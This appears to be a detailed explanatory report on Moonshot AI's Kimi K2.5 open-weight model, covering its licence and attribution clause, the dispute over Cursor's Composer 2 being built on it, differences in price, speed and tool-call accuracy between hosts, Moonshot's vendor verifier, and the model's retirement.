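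Under K2.5's licence, by contrast, a host of any size could set its own price and keep all the revenue without contacting Moonshot. The difference could matter if the US government tried to restrict Chinese models. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would clearly allow a ban on using openly published weights, because downloading them may count as an exempt transfer of information. A signed contract with Moonshot is easier to treat as a business transaction, which the government has more power to block. American companies that host K3 under such a contract are therefore more exposed to such restrictions than those that host K2.5.

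## A disputed commercial use: Cursor's Composer 2

Seven weeks after Moonshot released K2.5, a public argument began over whether Cursor had ignored the display clause. Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI and was valued at $29.3 billion. On March 19, 2026, it launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model from Kimi K2.5.

### The launch and the leaked name

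Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), called the model "frontier-level at coding" and credited its improvement to the company's first continued pretraining run. Continued pretraining means training an existing model further, so specialists could guess that Cursor had started from a model it already had or from someone else's. The post still doesn't name Kimi, though a later version links to a technical report that does.

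Composer 2 cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a sixth less than Moonshot charged for K2.5. Cursor made a faster version the default, at three times the price.

A developer known as Fynn identified the base within hours, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Fynn sent the editor's traffic through a proxy, a program that can record messages on their way to a server, and found this model name:

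`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

Anysphere makes Cursor. The "p" in "k2p5" stands for the decimal point, "rl" for reinforcement learning, and "0317" probably for March 17, two days before the launch. Fynn's post about it on X got 2.6 million views. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2.

Moonshot employees then ran their own check. Yulun Du, the company's head of pretraining, wrote on X that Composer 2 had the same tokenizer as Kimi, meaning it split text into tokens the same way. Du accused Cursor of disrespecting the licence and paying Moonshot no fees, but later deleted the post. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reproduced its text from another site's account. Two other Moonshot employees also raised the issue and deleted their posts, according to WhyOps, a technology blog.

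The tokenizer is good evidence that Composer 2 came from the Kimi family, because a model's weights are trained for one tokenizer and developers rarely change it afterwards. The tokenizer probably couldn't show whether the model was K2.5 or K2, but the leaked name identified it as K2.5.

### What the two companies said

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, responded on March 20 that Composer 2 had started from an open-source base, that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from that base, and that Cursor was following the licence "through our inference partner terms". The main post didn't name Kimi, and Robinson confirmed the name only after people pressed for it, according to deepakness's *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*.

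Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger said not mentioning Kimi in the launch post was "a miss" and promised to name the next model's base model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor the same day and said it was proud that K2.5 provided the foundation for Composer 2. In the statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot added that Cursor used K2.5 through the host Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

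The blogger deepakness thinks the Moonshot employees hadn't known about the arrangement and deleted their posts once Cursor explained it. Others speculated that Cursor had paid Moonshot after the posts spread. A misunderstanding seems more likely, since a day is very little time to negotiate a contract, and Cursor was already working with Fireworks while it trained Composer 2. But the work with Fireworks doesn't show when Moonshot gave its authorization, and Moonshot's statement doesn't give a date.

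### What Cursor added to K2.5

Later that month, the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) described the work in detail and named Kimi K2.5 as the base model. The team had also considered DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, both Chinese open-weight models. K2.5 scored highest on questions about code libraries, with 83.2% against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek was better at keeping track of a file through many edits and at predicting Cursor's private code. The team chose K2.5 because it was strong overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

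The version of K2.5 from before post-training is private, so Cursor presumably started from the finished one. It trained the model on a large collection of text, mostly code, first in passages of about 32,000 tokens and then in passages of up to 256,000. A short final stage used examples of specific coding tasks. Cursor also added layers that predict several tokens ahead, which makes the model run faster.

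The next phase was reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, where the model could edit files, run commands and search the web as it would for a customer. The model attempted each problem several times, and the training updated all its weights based on those attempts. The researchers also had to correct some bad habits. For example, when the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, they added rewards for better behaviour.

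Cursor also trained Composer 2 to summarize its own work when it nears the end of its context window. The model condenses what it has done to about 1,000 tokens and continues from there. Cursor rewarded summaries when the task eventually succeeded, so the model learned what to keep. According to VentureBeat, Cursor reports that this halved the errors caused by condensing and used a fifth of the tokens, compared with a carefully written summarizing prompt.

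Fireworks AI ran the model during this phase to produce the practice attempts, and Cursor's training machines calculated new weights from them. After every step, Fireworks downloaded only the changes, which took a few gigabytes instead of the size of the whole model. Because K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, small numerical differences could make the two sets of machines choose different experts for the same token. Fireworks therefore recorded which experts it had used, and Cursor's machines used nearly all the same ones. Fireworks gives a similar account of its role and names Kimi as the base, but doesn't discuss the licence.

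Cursor compared the result with the original K2.5:

| Test | K2.5, Moonshot's score | K2.5, Cursor's test | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | Not tested | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.0% | 65.1% | 73.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 50.8% | 47.3% | 61.7% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is large whichever K2.5 score is used. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 beats K2.5 by 8.6 points in Cursor's test but by only 0.7 points if Moonshot's score for K2.5 is right, and the Cursor team calls the two models similar on this test. The largest gain is on CursorBench, a private test based on real work by Cursor's engineers. Cursor wanted Composer 2 to do better at this kind of work, but outsiders can't check the result, and K2.5 wasn't trained to use Cursor's tools.

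These results support Cursor's claim that Composer 2 is much more than K2.5 under a new name. So does Robinson's estimate, which implies that Cursor used about three times as much computation to train the model as Moonshot did. But neither changes what the licence requires, because the display clause has no exception for derivative works trained mostly by someone else.

### Revenue and the missing name

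Cursor's revenue was far above the clause's threshold of $20 million a month. The figures below come from Silicon Canals, a technology news site.

| Date | Annualized revenue | Per month | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Over $1 billion | Over $83 million | 4 |
| March 2026 | Over $2 billion | Over $167 million | 8 |
| June 2026 | $4 billion | $333 million | 17 |

Cursor announced the first figure, and the other two come from press reports. Companies usually calculate annualized revenue by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve, so dividing it by twelve should give roughly the monthly figure that the clause uses.

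Customers could get Composer 2 only as part of Cursor, so all of Cursor's revenue probably counts towards the threshold. Even if only revenue from Composer 2 counted, it would have to be less than 12% of the March figure to stay below the threshold.

WhyOps, a blog, says that the name "Kimi K2.5" appeared nowhere in Cursor's interface. It is a weak source for this, but the events support the claim. Fynn wouldn't have needed to intercept the editor's traffic if the name had been on the screen, and neither Robinson nor Sanger replied that it was there. Two months later, Digital Applied wrote that nobody had yet publicly confirmed whether the interface showed the name.

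If only the public licence applied, Cursor was therefore probably in breach at launch. It had changed K2.5's weights on its own training machines, so it couldn't easily argue that, as a host's customer, it never obtained a copy of the model.

### The agreement through Fireworks

Cursor's defence depends on the terms it had through Fireworks. Moonshot can offer a company different terms from those in the public licence. If Moonshot's agreement with Fireworks let large customers use K2.5 without displaying its name, Cursor complied even though its users saw no credit. The agreement could instead have kept the display requirement and left Fireworks to pass it on to customers.

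Fireworks probably couldn't have removed the requirement by itself, because a company that sublicenses a model normally can't grant more rights than it has. Cursor therefore needed Moonshot's consent, and the phrase "authorized commercial partnership" suggests that it had some form of consent. But Moonshot's statement doesn't mention the display clause or any payment, or make clear which companies were parties to the agreement.

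VentureBeat says that Cursor's use was commercially licensed, but ends its article by suggesting that Cursor may not have met the attribution requirement at first. Both could be true if Moonshot had authorized the use but not the omission of credit, or if it later agreed to overlook the omission.

Contrary to some of the accusations, the licence does not prohibit commercial use or require the fees that Du complained about. Du may have meant that a company unwilling to show the name should have paid for different terms.

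The critics' best argument is that the clause requires credit that users can see, which a private contract doesn't provide. This is a fairly weak legal argument, because the clause protects Moonshot's interest in being named, and Moonshot can waive that. It is much stronger as a complaint about openness. VentureBeat argues that business customers need to know which model is inside a product to judge its security and legal risks. It suggests that Cursor kept quiet because its valuation depended on being seen as an AI research company, and because some customers are wary of Chinese technology. Cursor hasn't confirmed either motive, but Sanger conceded that the company should have named Kimi.

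None of the three companies has published the terms, and no court has interpreted the clause in this dispute, so outsiders can't tell whether Cursor complied. Another company above the thresholds would be unwise to rely on this case to leave the name out. Without its own agreement, it would still have to follow the public licence.

The case also suggests that the clause is hard to police when a company keeps its modified weights private. Cursor's use became known because the company had left "kimi" in a model name that customers could intercept. Without that name, the tokenizer would still have been a clue, but only to someone who suspected the model and tested it.

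### Credit in later models

Cursor began naming Kimi more openly within days. Sasha Rush, introducing the technical report in *A technical report on Composer 2*, thanked the teams behind K2.5 and several open-source tools, and separately thanked Fireworks for its "collaboration and partnership". This wording is consistent with Cursor having dealt with Fireworks and not directly with Moonshot, though an acknowledgement is weak evidence about a contract.

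Cursor kept Sanger's promise when it released Composer 2.5 on May 18, 2026. Its user forum announcement, *Composer 2.5 is now live!*, has a separate item headed "Built on Kimi K2.5". The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reported that Cursor used the same Kimi weights as before but said 85% of the computation now went into its own additional training. If Cursor measured both models in the same way, its share of the computation rose from about three times Moonshot's to nearly six times.

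The product page, Cursor's *Composer*, also names K2.5 as the base, both in a section about the model's origins and in the answers to common questions. This is clear public credit, but if the display clause applied to Cursor, a notice on a website rather than in the editor might not be enough.

Cursor has also been moving away from Kimi. It said in May that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total computation. A model trained that way would contain none of K2.5's weights, so the display clause wouldn't cover it. In July, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor, according to *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026).

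Verdict reported that SpaceX completed its acquisition of Cursor on August 14, 2026. By November 30, the editor had become Grok Build, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). In December, the Composer product page announced the new name at the top but still offered Composer 2.5 and credited Kimi K2.5 as its base.

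## What listings and tests of other hosts show

A week after K2.5's release, eight companies, including Moonshot, sold it through an API, according to *Kimi K2.5 API Pricing 2026* (2026) on the price comparison site Price Per Token. Token Monopoly's *Best value Kimi K2.5 API providers* counted 19 in June. By December 2, only two were left on OpenRouter. The hosts used the same published weights, but their speeds, limits and features differed widely, and tests of earlier Kimi models suggest that answer quality can differ too.

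### Who sold access

The big cloud platforms, including Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure, Alibaba Cloud and Cloudflare, sold K2.5 alongside their other computing services, so a business that already used one of them could add the model without a new supplier. NVIDIA gave members of its developer programme free access for prototyping. Specialist hosts, such as Fireworks AI, Together, Baseten, DeepInfra and Nebius, mostly run models for paying customers and compete on price and speed.

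OpenRouter gives developers one API for many hosts. A developer can choose the fastest host or the cheapest, and if one fails, OpenRouter tries another. This makes an application more reliable, but two requests in the same conversation may go to companies with different set-ups, and the new host won't have the earlier text in its cache. Developers can avoid this by restricting requests to one host.

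Azure and Alibaba Cloud each offered two versions of Kimi K2.5 with different features. On Azure, the version Microsoft ran accepted images, while the one Fireworks ran accepted only text. Alibaba Cloud's own version couldn't force answers into a set structure or continue an answer that the developer had started, but the version it listed as Moonshot's could do both. Both Alibaba Cloud versions also accepted video, so NVIDIA's statement that only Moonshot's interface did so was either wrong or soon out of date.

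### Prices, speed and limits

The table gives a sample of what hosts offered. The February figures come from Price Per Token, which took them from OpenRouter and Helicone. The speeds are April measurements by Artificial Analysis, from *Kimi K2.5 (Reasoning) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* and a companion page on the model with thinking turned off. Alibaba's price comes from LLM Gateway, a reseller, and the December figures come from OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI*. A dash means that neither these sources nor the host's own page gives a figure.

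| Host | Input / output price per million tokens | Context window (tokens) | Inputs | Output tokens per second | Uptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | $0.60 / $3.00 (February 3) | 262,144 | Text, images, video | 39 (April) | 97.3% (February 3) |
| Alibaba Cloud | $0.57 / $3.01 (undated) | 262,144 | Text, images, video | – | – |
| Amazon Bedrock | – | 256K | Text, images | – | – |
| Azure, run by Microsoft | – | 262,144 | Text, images | – | – |
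| Cloudflare | – | 256,000 (March 19) | Text, images | – | – |
| DeepInfra | $0.45 / $2.25 (April) | – | – | – | – |
| Fireworks AI | $0.60 / $3.00 (February 3) | 262,144 (on Azure) | Text (on Azure) | 410 (April) | – |
| Novita | $0.57 / $2.85 (February 3) | – | – | 54 (April, no thinking) | 99.2% (February 3) |
| Together | $0.50 / $2.80 (February 3) | – | – | 33 (April, no thinking) | 91.5% (February 3) |
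| Last two hosts on OpenRouter | $0.50 / $2.50 and $0.60 / $3.00 (December 2) | 262,144 | Text, images | 22 and 84 | 99.24% and 99.97% |

Speeds varied far more than prices among the 15 services that Artificial Analysis tested with thinking on. The fastest was 11 times as fast as the slowest, while the most expensive cost a third more than the cheapest. Moonshot's own API was among the slowest. Artificial Analysis assumes the same amount of reasoning for every host, about 2,000 tokens judging by its figures. At that length, Fireworks would take under 7 seconds to think and write a 500-token answer, while Moonshot would take more than a minute at the same list price.

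Li, He and colleagues found a similar pattern in late 2025, before K2.5 existed (*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, 2026). Most hosts' prices for popular open-weight models were within 5% of the maker's, while speed, context limits and error handling differed much more. Several of the researchers work for AI Ping, which directs requests to different hosts, so they have an interest in showing that the choice of host matters. Artificial Analysis' figures for K2.5 support their finding on speed.

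Speed measurements can go out of date quickly. In early April, Artificial Analysis tested eight hosts with thinking turned off, and Together was the slowest at 33 tokens per second. DeepInfra later published a comparison of 17 hosts in which Together was the fastest, at 431 tokens per second. DeepInfra recommends itself overall, but it had no reason to overstate a competitor's speed.

Reliability also varied between hosts in the first week. OpenRouter later defined uptime as the share of requests that succeed. If the February figures use the same definition, about one request in 37 to Moonshot failed, compared with one in 250 to GMICloud and more than one in seven to Chutes. Launch week is unusually busy, so these figures are weak evidence of reliability in later months.

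In late August, OpenRouter listed K2.5 at $0.375 per million input tokens and $2.025 per million output tokens. By December, most hosts had gone, and the cheaper of the two left charged a third more for input and almost a quarter more for output. Unlike the other host, it discounted cached input. With 72% of its input coming from the cache, its customers paid an average of $0.247 per million input tokens, less than half the other host's $0.60.

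### What buyers gained and lost

Customers of other hosts didn't have to send their data to Moonshot. Amazon offered K2.5 in 13 regions, including Virginia, London, Stockholm, Tokyo and São Paulo, and processed each request in the region the customer chose. Alibaba Cloud ran it in Beijing and Tokyo. Microsoft said its own version had no third-party dependencies, which matters to a company that has approved Microsoft but not Fireworks. The Fireworks version had looser terms. Microsoft says in *FW-Kimi-K2.6*, which covers the next model on the same service, that customer data leaves Microsoft's systems and that its data residency terms don't apply.

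In December, OpenRouter couldn't keep K2.5 requests inside the European Union, even though Amazon, one of its two remaining hosts for the model, offered it in Stockholm. A European customer who needed requests to stay in the EU had to use Amazon directly.

Some hosts added services. Cloudflare's *Moonshot AI Kimi K2.5 now available on Workers AI* describes a queue for non-urgent work, such as overnight code scans, and reports that queued requests usually ran within five minutes in internal tests. Fireworks let some customers train all of K2.5's weights with reinforcement learning. Cursor did this kind of training on a much larger scale for Composer 2.

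The other hosts' shortcomings were mostly missing features and tighter limits. Amazon capped each response at 16K tokens and each image at 3 megabytes. It was also the only one of the 15 services in Artificial Analysis' comparison without a JSON mode. Two of the fast services, DeepInfra Turbo and Nebius Fast, didn't support tool calls, which ruled them out for most agents.

Amazon's page also says that using K2.5 through Bedrock counts as access through "Certified Inference Partners". The term is absent from K2.5's licence but appears in K3's, which exempts customers of such partners from displaying the model's name. Amazon may have applied a general note about Kimi models to K2.5. A large customer that wanted to rely on Amazon's statement would need to see the agreement behind it.

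### Why the same weights can give different answers

A host has to put each request into the exact text format the model requires, run the model, and turn the output into an answer or a tool call. A mistake at any stage can make a good model give poor results.

The best-documented case involves an older model, K2 0905, which is a September 2025 update of K2. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* compares Moonshot's own API with a developer's copy of the model running on vLLM, the program that many hosts use. On a standard set of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's API made 1,286 valid tool calls and the developer's copy made 218.

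The developer found three faults:

- The software left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often just continued the user's text.
- When an earlier message was empty, the software converted it into a data structure, and the chat template printed that structure into the conversation as if it were text.
- The model sometimes labelled a tool call `search:2` instead of `functions.search:2`. The software couldn't read the shorter label and threw away the whole call, even if the rest was correct.

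After Moonshot helped repair the template, valid calls rose to 1,007. Most of the remaining failures came from the model calling tools that weren't available in the request. Moonshot's API prevents this with its Enforcer, which blocks any token that would name an unavailable tool. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. The API also corrected badly formed labels in earlier messages before the model saw them. So part of the gap came from safeguards that Moonshot used itself but hadn't included in the download.

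K2.5 had similar problems at launch, including the chat template faults that Moonshot corrected two days later. Fireworks' *The Benchmark Gap* describes several more. K2.5 occasionally stopped mid-reasoning without making a planned tool call, and Fireworks puts the rate at roughly 1% of the affected requests. Fireworks fixed this by preventing the model from ending its reply during reasoning, and says that Moonshot's API does something similar. Some applications also sent back an empty reasoning field from an earlier turn, which the template turned into the word "None". The word then appeared throughout the conversation, and the model sometimes began to repeat it.

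One of Fireworks' launch-day faults was in its servers rather than the model. When overloaded, they sent empty replies marked as successful instead of a message to try again later, so applications didn't retry and their users got nothing. Li and colleagues found the same fault at other hosts.

Output limits can lower test scores even when a host runs the model correctly. K2.5 used an average of about 25,000 tokens on each AIME mathematics problem, so the 16K limit on Amazon Bedrock would cut off a typical attempt before the answer. A tester could mistake the low score for a fault in Amazon's deployment. Fireworks raised its default limit to 32,000 tokens because a common version of SWE-Bench doesn't set its own limit.

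Default settings matter too. Moonshot sets top-p to 0.95 in thinking mode, so the model picks each token from the most likely candidates that together make up 95% of the probability. NVIDIA's sample code sets it to 1, which allows any token. An unlikely token does little harm in a short answer, but over thousands of tokens of reasoning there are many more chances for one to send the model in a wrong direction.

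A host can also quantize the model further. NVIDIA's converted version lost almost nothing on four text benchmarks, but customers usually can't see which version a host is using. On Hacker News, the operator of a service similar to OpenRouter said they had dropped all third-party hosts because some were "obviously lying" about quantization, but gave no evidence in the post.

### How the Kimi Vendor Verifier works

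Moonshot AI began testing other hosts after users of K2 complained about tool calls. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* compared each host's tool calls with those of the official API. After K2 Thinking came out in November 2025, users also reported lower benchmark scores than Moonshot's. Moonshot traced many of these to wrong settings, so it set fixed values for temperature and top-p on its own API. It then found a large gap between its API and another company's on a test it calls LiveBenchmark, and similar gaps at many other hosts.

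It expanded the tool into the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which it published alongside K2.6 in April 2026. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six tests:

| Test | What the host has to do | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Enforce the required temperature and other settings | Wrong or unprotected settings |
| OCRBench | Read text in images | Broken image input |
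| MMMU Pro | Answer questions about many kinds of images | Mistakes in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Solve mathematics problems that need long reasoning | Cache errors and damage from quantization |
| K2VV ToolCall | Call tools at the right time and in the right format | Template and parsing faults |
| SWE-Bench | Repair software over many steps | Failures in long coding tasks |

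A host must pass pre-verification before the other tests begin. OCRBench takes five minutes, so it catches obvious failures early. Moonshot hasn't published its SWE-Bench set-up because that set-up depends on a separate environment for running code. The full set of tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs each.

A customer can run parts of the verifier for much less than the full set. For AIME 2025, the verifier runs each of the 30 problems 32 times. At K2.5's average output length, these 960 attempts would produce about 24 million tokens, which would have cost $72 at Moonshot's price.

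The tool-call test sends 4,000 requests to the host and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's API. *Trigger similarity* is an F1 score for whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's. *Schema accuracy* is the share of the host's tool calls that have the right fields and data types. A host can score well on one measure and badly on the other.

Trigger similarity cannot be a very strict test, because the model's choices are partly random. When Moonshot tested its own API against itself with K2 Thinking, the average score was only 76%, so about a quarter of the tool calls came on different requests. Moonshot therefore accepts any score above 73%. The official API called a tool on 1,958 of the 4,000 requests, so a broken host that called one every time would still score 66%. A slightly altered model could easily pass the test, though it can detect a badly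 configured host.

### Results for K2 and K2 Thinking

Moonshot published results for K2 0905 and K2 Thinking from November 15, 2025. The table shows schema accuracy for the hosts that Moonshot tested on both models, and for vLLM and SGLang.

| Host or software | K2 0905 | K2 Thinking | Trigger similarity below Moonshot's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% | Neither |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% | Neither |
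| SiliconFlow | 99.8% | 99.0% | Neither |
| Novita | 100% | 96.5% | K2 Thinking (72.2%) |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% | Neither |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% | K2 Thinking (68.1%) |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% | Neither |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% | Neither |
| SGLang | 73.1% | 95.5% | Neither |
| vLLM | 76.0% | 87.2% | Neither |

These differences matter most for agents. If an agent makes ten tool calls and each has an 84.6% chance of being valid, all ten will be valid only 19% of the time. At 99.0%, the figure is about 90%. Agents can often notice an error and retry, so they would do better in practice, but retries take time and cost money.

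Several hosts' scores for K2 0905 are close to those of vLLM and SGLang, between 72% and 76%. These hosts were probably running one of the two programs without anything like Moonshot's Enforcer. If so, their scores reflect an engineering shortcoming and are not evidence that they secretly swapped the model.

The trigger scores reflect different problems at different hosts. Chutes' version of K2 Thinking called tools 3,657 times. Judging by its F1 score, it made nearly all the calls Moonshot's API made, plus about 1,700 more. Nebius's version of K2 0905 scored 50.6% and seems to have made too few calls, missing more than 60% of those expected. On Groq, the same model's calls were all valid, but it scored only 69.5% for making them on the right requests.

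These results can't be assumed to hold for K2.5, because a host's accuracy can vary from one model to another. DeepInfra's schema accuracy fell by 13 points from one Kimi model to another tested on the same day, while AtlasCloud's rose by 23. A host may also have fixed its software in the two months before K2.5 came out.

### Results for K2.5

There is much less evidence about K2.5 itself. Moonshot promises a public leaderboard of hosts in its post on the new verifier, but the post gives scores only for Moonshot's own API, which scored 91.0% on OCRBench, 98.4% on AIME and 78.8% on MMMU Pro. Moonshot published these scores with K2.6, and K2.5 scored 96.1% on AIME at launch, so K2.5 hosts can't fairly be judged against them.

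Fireworks ran the verifier on K2.5 and says its service matched the official API. It averaged most scores over three runs and added longer agent tests to look for problems the verifier might miss. This is useful evidence, but Fireworks sells the service it tested. It also lets customers change the temperature, which Moonshot's pre-verification is meant to rule out, so its claim of a match seems to concern the benchmark scores.

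Fireworks also points out that the tool-call test for K2.5 runs only with thinking off. Fireworks saw unstable results when thinking and tools were on together, and believed the model itself was the cause. Many agents use this combination, so a good score in the verifier doesn't guarantee that a host will be reliable for them.

### Moonshot as judge and competitor

Moonshot sells K2.5 in competition with the hosts it tests, and it scores them by how closely they match its own product. A host whose model made better decisions about tools would lose points where those decisions differed from Moonshot's. Moonshot also used the results in its marketing, telling developers in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that the official API gives "a major performance boost" for tool calls.

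The objection is weaker for schema accuracy, because whether a tool call has the required fields doesn't depend on how Moonshot's API responded, and anyone with the data can check it. Moonshot also gave some competitors perfect scores, and published the test code and half of the requests. EvalScope, a separate testing tool, includes its own version of the test, so customers can run it without relying on Moonshot's published tables. But that version still uses Moonshot's answers as the standard for trigger similarity.

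The vLLM investigation supports Moonshot's basic claim better, since an outside developer reproduced a large gap and found the causes. Moonshot was partly responsible, because some of the fixes were to its own template. Moonshot cites another outside test, by Andon Labs, as confirmation that its API handled tool calls better than other hosts', but that test predates K2.5.

Artificial Analysis independently compared K2.5 hosts on speed, price and features, but not on answer quality. Scores from different testers can't show which hosts give better answers. On GPQA Diamond, K2.5 scored 87.9% in Artificial Analysis' test and 84.1% in Vals AI's, according to OpenRouter's page, but the difference may come from the host, the settings or the instructions.

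Researchers are developing more general ways to check a host. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the tested services for Meta's Llama models differed from the published weights. Such a difference doesn't prove cheating. *API-TAIL* (2026) argues that honest hosts run the same model in many legitimate ways, so a fair audit has to compare a host with a range of acceptable set-ups instead of a single official one. Moonshot's verifier compares hosts only with the official set-up.

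Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, tested seven hosted versions of DeepSeek. They measured how far each host's output differed from a trusted copy on average, and how large its occasional deviations were. Neither measure was closely related to scores on GPQA Diamond. But for hosts with large occasional deviations, Terminal-Bench scores fell as the tasks gave those deviations more chances to occur. A host could therefore do well on short questions and still fail at long agent tasks. The researchers also warn that a host can recognise a public test and send those requests to a better model, which is a risk for any verifier with published questions. They work at Tencent, an investor in Moonshot, but their method doesn't use Moonshot's API as its standard.

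These studies make it plausible that some K2.5 hosts served a worse model than Moonshot did, but they don't identify any. A buyer's best check would have been to run a few dozen of its own tasks on two or three hosts, with the same settings and length limits, and to repeat them from time to time.

### Usage and revenue

Soon after launch, K2.5 was the third most used model on OpenRouter, behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Cheng in *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad*. A copy of OpenRouter's page from May, after K2.6 had come out, ranks it 24th for the week. These ranks cover only requests made through OpenRouter, so they leave out Kimi's website and app, privately run copies, and customers who went directly to Moonshot or another host, as Cursor did with Fireworks. They are also a poor measure of the number of users, because one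 coding agent can use as many tokens as thousands of short chats.

The revenue figures come from Moonshot or from unnamed sources. TechNode, citing the Chinese outlet Tech Web, reported in February that K2.5 had brought in more revenue in about 20 days than the whole company had in 2025. The report's sources were unnamed, and it gave no amounts. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million by April. At that rate, revenue over 20 days would be about $5.5 million, so either revenue in 2025 was very low, the company was earning much more than $100 million a year, or the 20 days included many annual subscriptions paid in advance.

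Cheng reported that Moonshot told investors that its overseas revenue had overtaken its domestic revenue, and that its paying users worldwide had quadrupled within days of the launch. Moonshot gave no starting figures for either claim. It was raising more than $700 million at the time, from investors including Alibaba and Tencent, so it had a strong reason to present its growth favourably.

Even if accurate, these figures don't measure how widely people used K2.5. Its licence let hosts keep everything they earned from it, so Moonshot's revenue might not include most of the business described in this section.

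## What the retirement notices show about continued access

Moonshot and several hosts withdrew K2.5 between April and August 2026 to make room for newer models. Some then returned an error to requests for K2.5, while others served K2.6 instead and charged more.

| Date in 2026 | Service | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| By July | Kimi.com and the Kimi app | Removed K2.5 from the list of models |
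| May 30 (planned) | Cloudflare | Sent K2.5 requests to K2.6 |
| After July 16 | Moonshot's API | Closed K2.5 to new customers |
| July 24 | Baseten | Returned an error |
| August 31, midnight | Tencent's CloudBase | Sent K2.5 requests to K2.6 |
| August 31, 16:00 | Moonshot's API | Returned an error |

### Moonshot's own services

Moonshot AI probably removed K2.5 from Kimi.com first. When K2.6 came out on April 20, the website offered it in Instant, Thinking, Agent and Agent Swarm versions, according to TestingCatalog's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K2.6 on Kimi Chat and APIs* (2026). K2.5 had the same four modes, so Moonshot may have replaced it that day, less than 12 weeks after K2.5's release. By July, Moonshot let users choose only K2.6, K3 or K3 Cluster, the successor to Agent Swarm.

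K2.7 Code was the default model in Kimi Code by mid-June, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code* (2026). That model works only with thinking on, so Moonshot automatically sent requests with thinking off to K2.6, which suggests that K2.5 was no longer available there. The newer K3.1 Pro models also require thinking, but Kimi Code now rejects requests that turn it off, according to Moonshot AI's *Model Configuration*.

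K2.5 remained available longest through the API. Moonshot closed the model to newly registered customers after K3's launch, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware. Existing customers could use it for about six more weeks. Moonshot announced the final date on the social network Weibo on August 24, according to 凤凰网科技's *月之暗面Kimi K2.5本月底退役，2.8万亿参数K3已全面接棒* (2026), a Chinese news report. Moonshot gave only a week's public notice, though it may have told its API customers earlier.

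At 16:00 on August 31, calls to K2.5 began returning error 404, "model not found". Moonshot AI wrote in its changelog that the retirement covered "all platforms", which must mean its own, because Amazon still offered the model. Its main documentation site gives the same date and lists K3 as the recommended replacement. K2.6 was still on sale and much cheaper than K3.

K2.5 was available through the API for 216 days. In November, Moonshot AI still listed it in *AI Models*, a catalogue on its website, but no longer offered it in chat or through the API.

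### The hosts that dropped it

Cloudflare began offering K2.5 on March 19, according to its *赋能智能体* (2026). It first planned to withdraw the model on May 10, then postponed the date to May 30. Even with the extension, the model would have been available there for only 72 days.

Baseten's customers had a similar experience. Baseten's *Model API Deprecation Notice (Kimi K2 0905, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek v3.2)* recommended K2.5 to customers about to lose those three models on March 6. Baseten then ended K2.5 on July 24, according to its *Model API Deprecation (GLM 5.1, GLM 5, Kimi K2.5, Nemotron Super 120B)*. Anyone who had followed the advice in March had to move again 20 weeks later.

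CloudBase, Tencent's platform for app developers, scheduled its retirement of K2.5 for the start of August 31, Beijing time. In its *Notice on the Offline of Kimi-K2.5 Model*, CloudBase told customers to change the model name in their code and warned that it would switch any remaining requests to K2.6 at K2.6's price. On the evening of August 31, a request for `kimi-k2.5` would therefore have returned an error from Moonshot but a K2.6 answer from CloudBase.

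Moonshot plans to retire K2.6 as well, at the end of December, and closed it to new API customers on October 31, according to TrustList's *Moonshot to retire its Kimi K2 API models by the end of December*. Another host, Doubleword, dropped K2.6 on October 30 and suggested GLM 5.3, which isn't a Kimi model, as a replacement. Moonshot closed both K2.5 and K2.6 to new customers before their retirement dates, so closed sign-ups are a useful early warning.

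### Where K2.5 is available in December 2026

Amazon Bedrock is the best-documented service that still offers K2.5. In November, Amazon listed the model as active, with no end date. The earliest it could end is January 27, 2027, a year after launch. But Amazon also sets a "legacy" period of at least six months, which hadn't begun in November. If the whole period has to pass before Amazon shuts the model down, K2.5 should stay available until at least May 2027.

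| Route | Status | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Available | November |
| OpenRouter | Available through Amazon and one other host | December 2 |
| Downloaded weights | Usable by anyone with a copy and suitable hardware | Moonshot's files were online in late August |
| Baseten, on a dedicated deployment | Offered on request | July |
| Microsoft Azure | Uncertain | Listed in late July |
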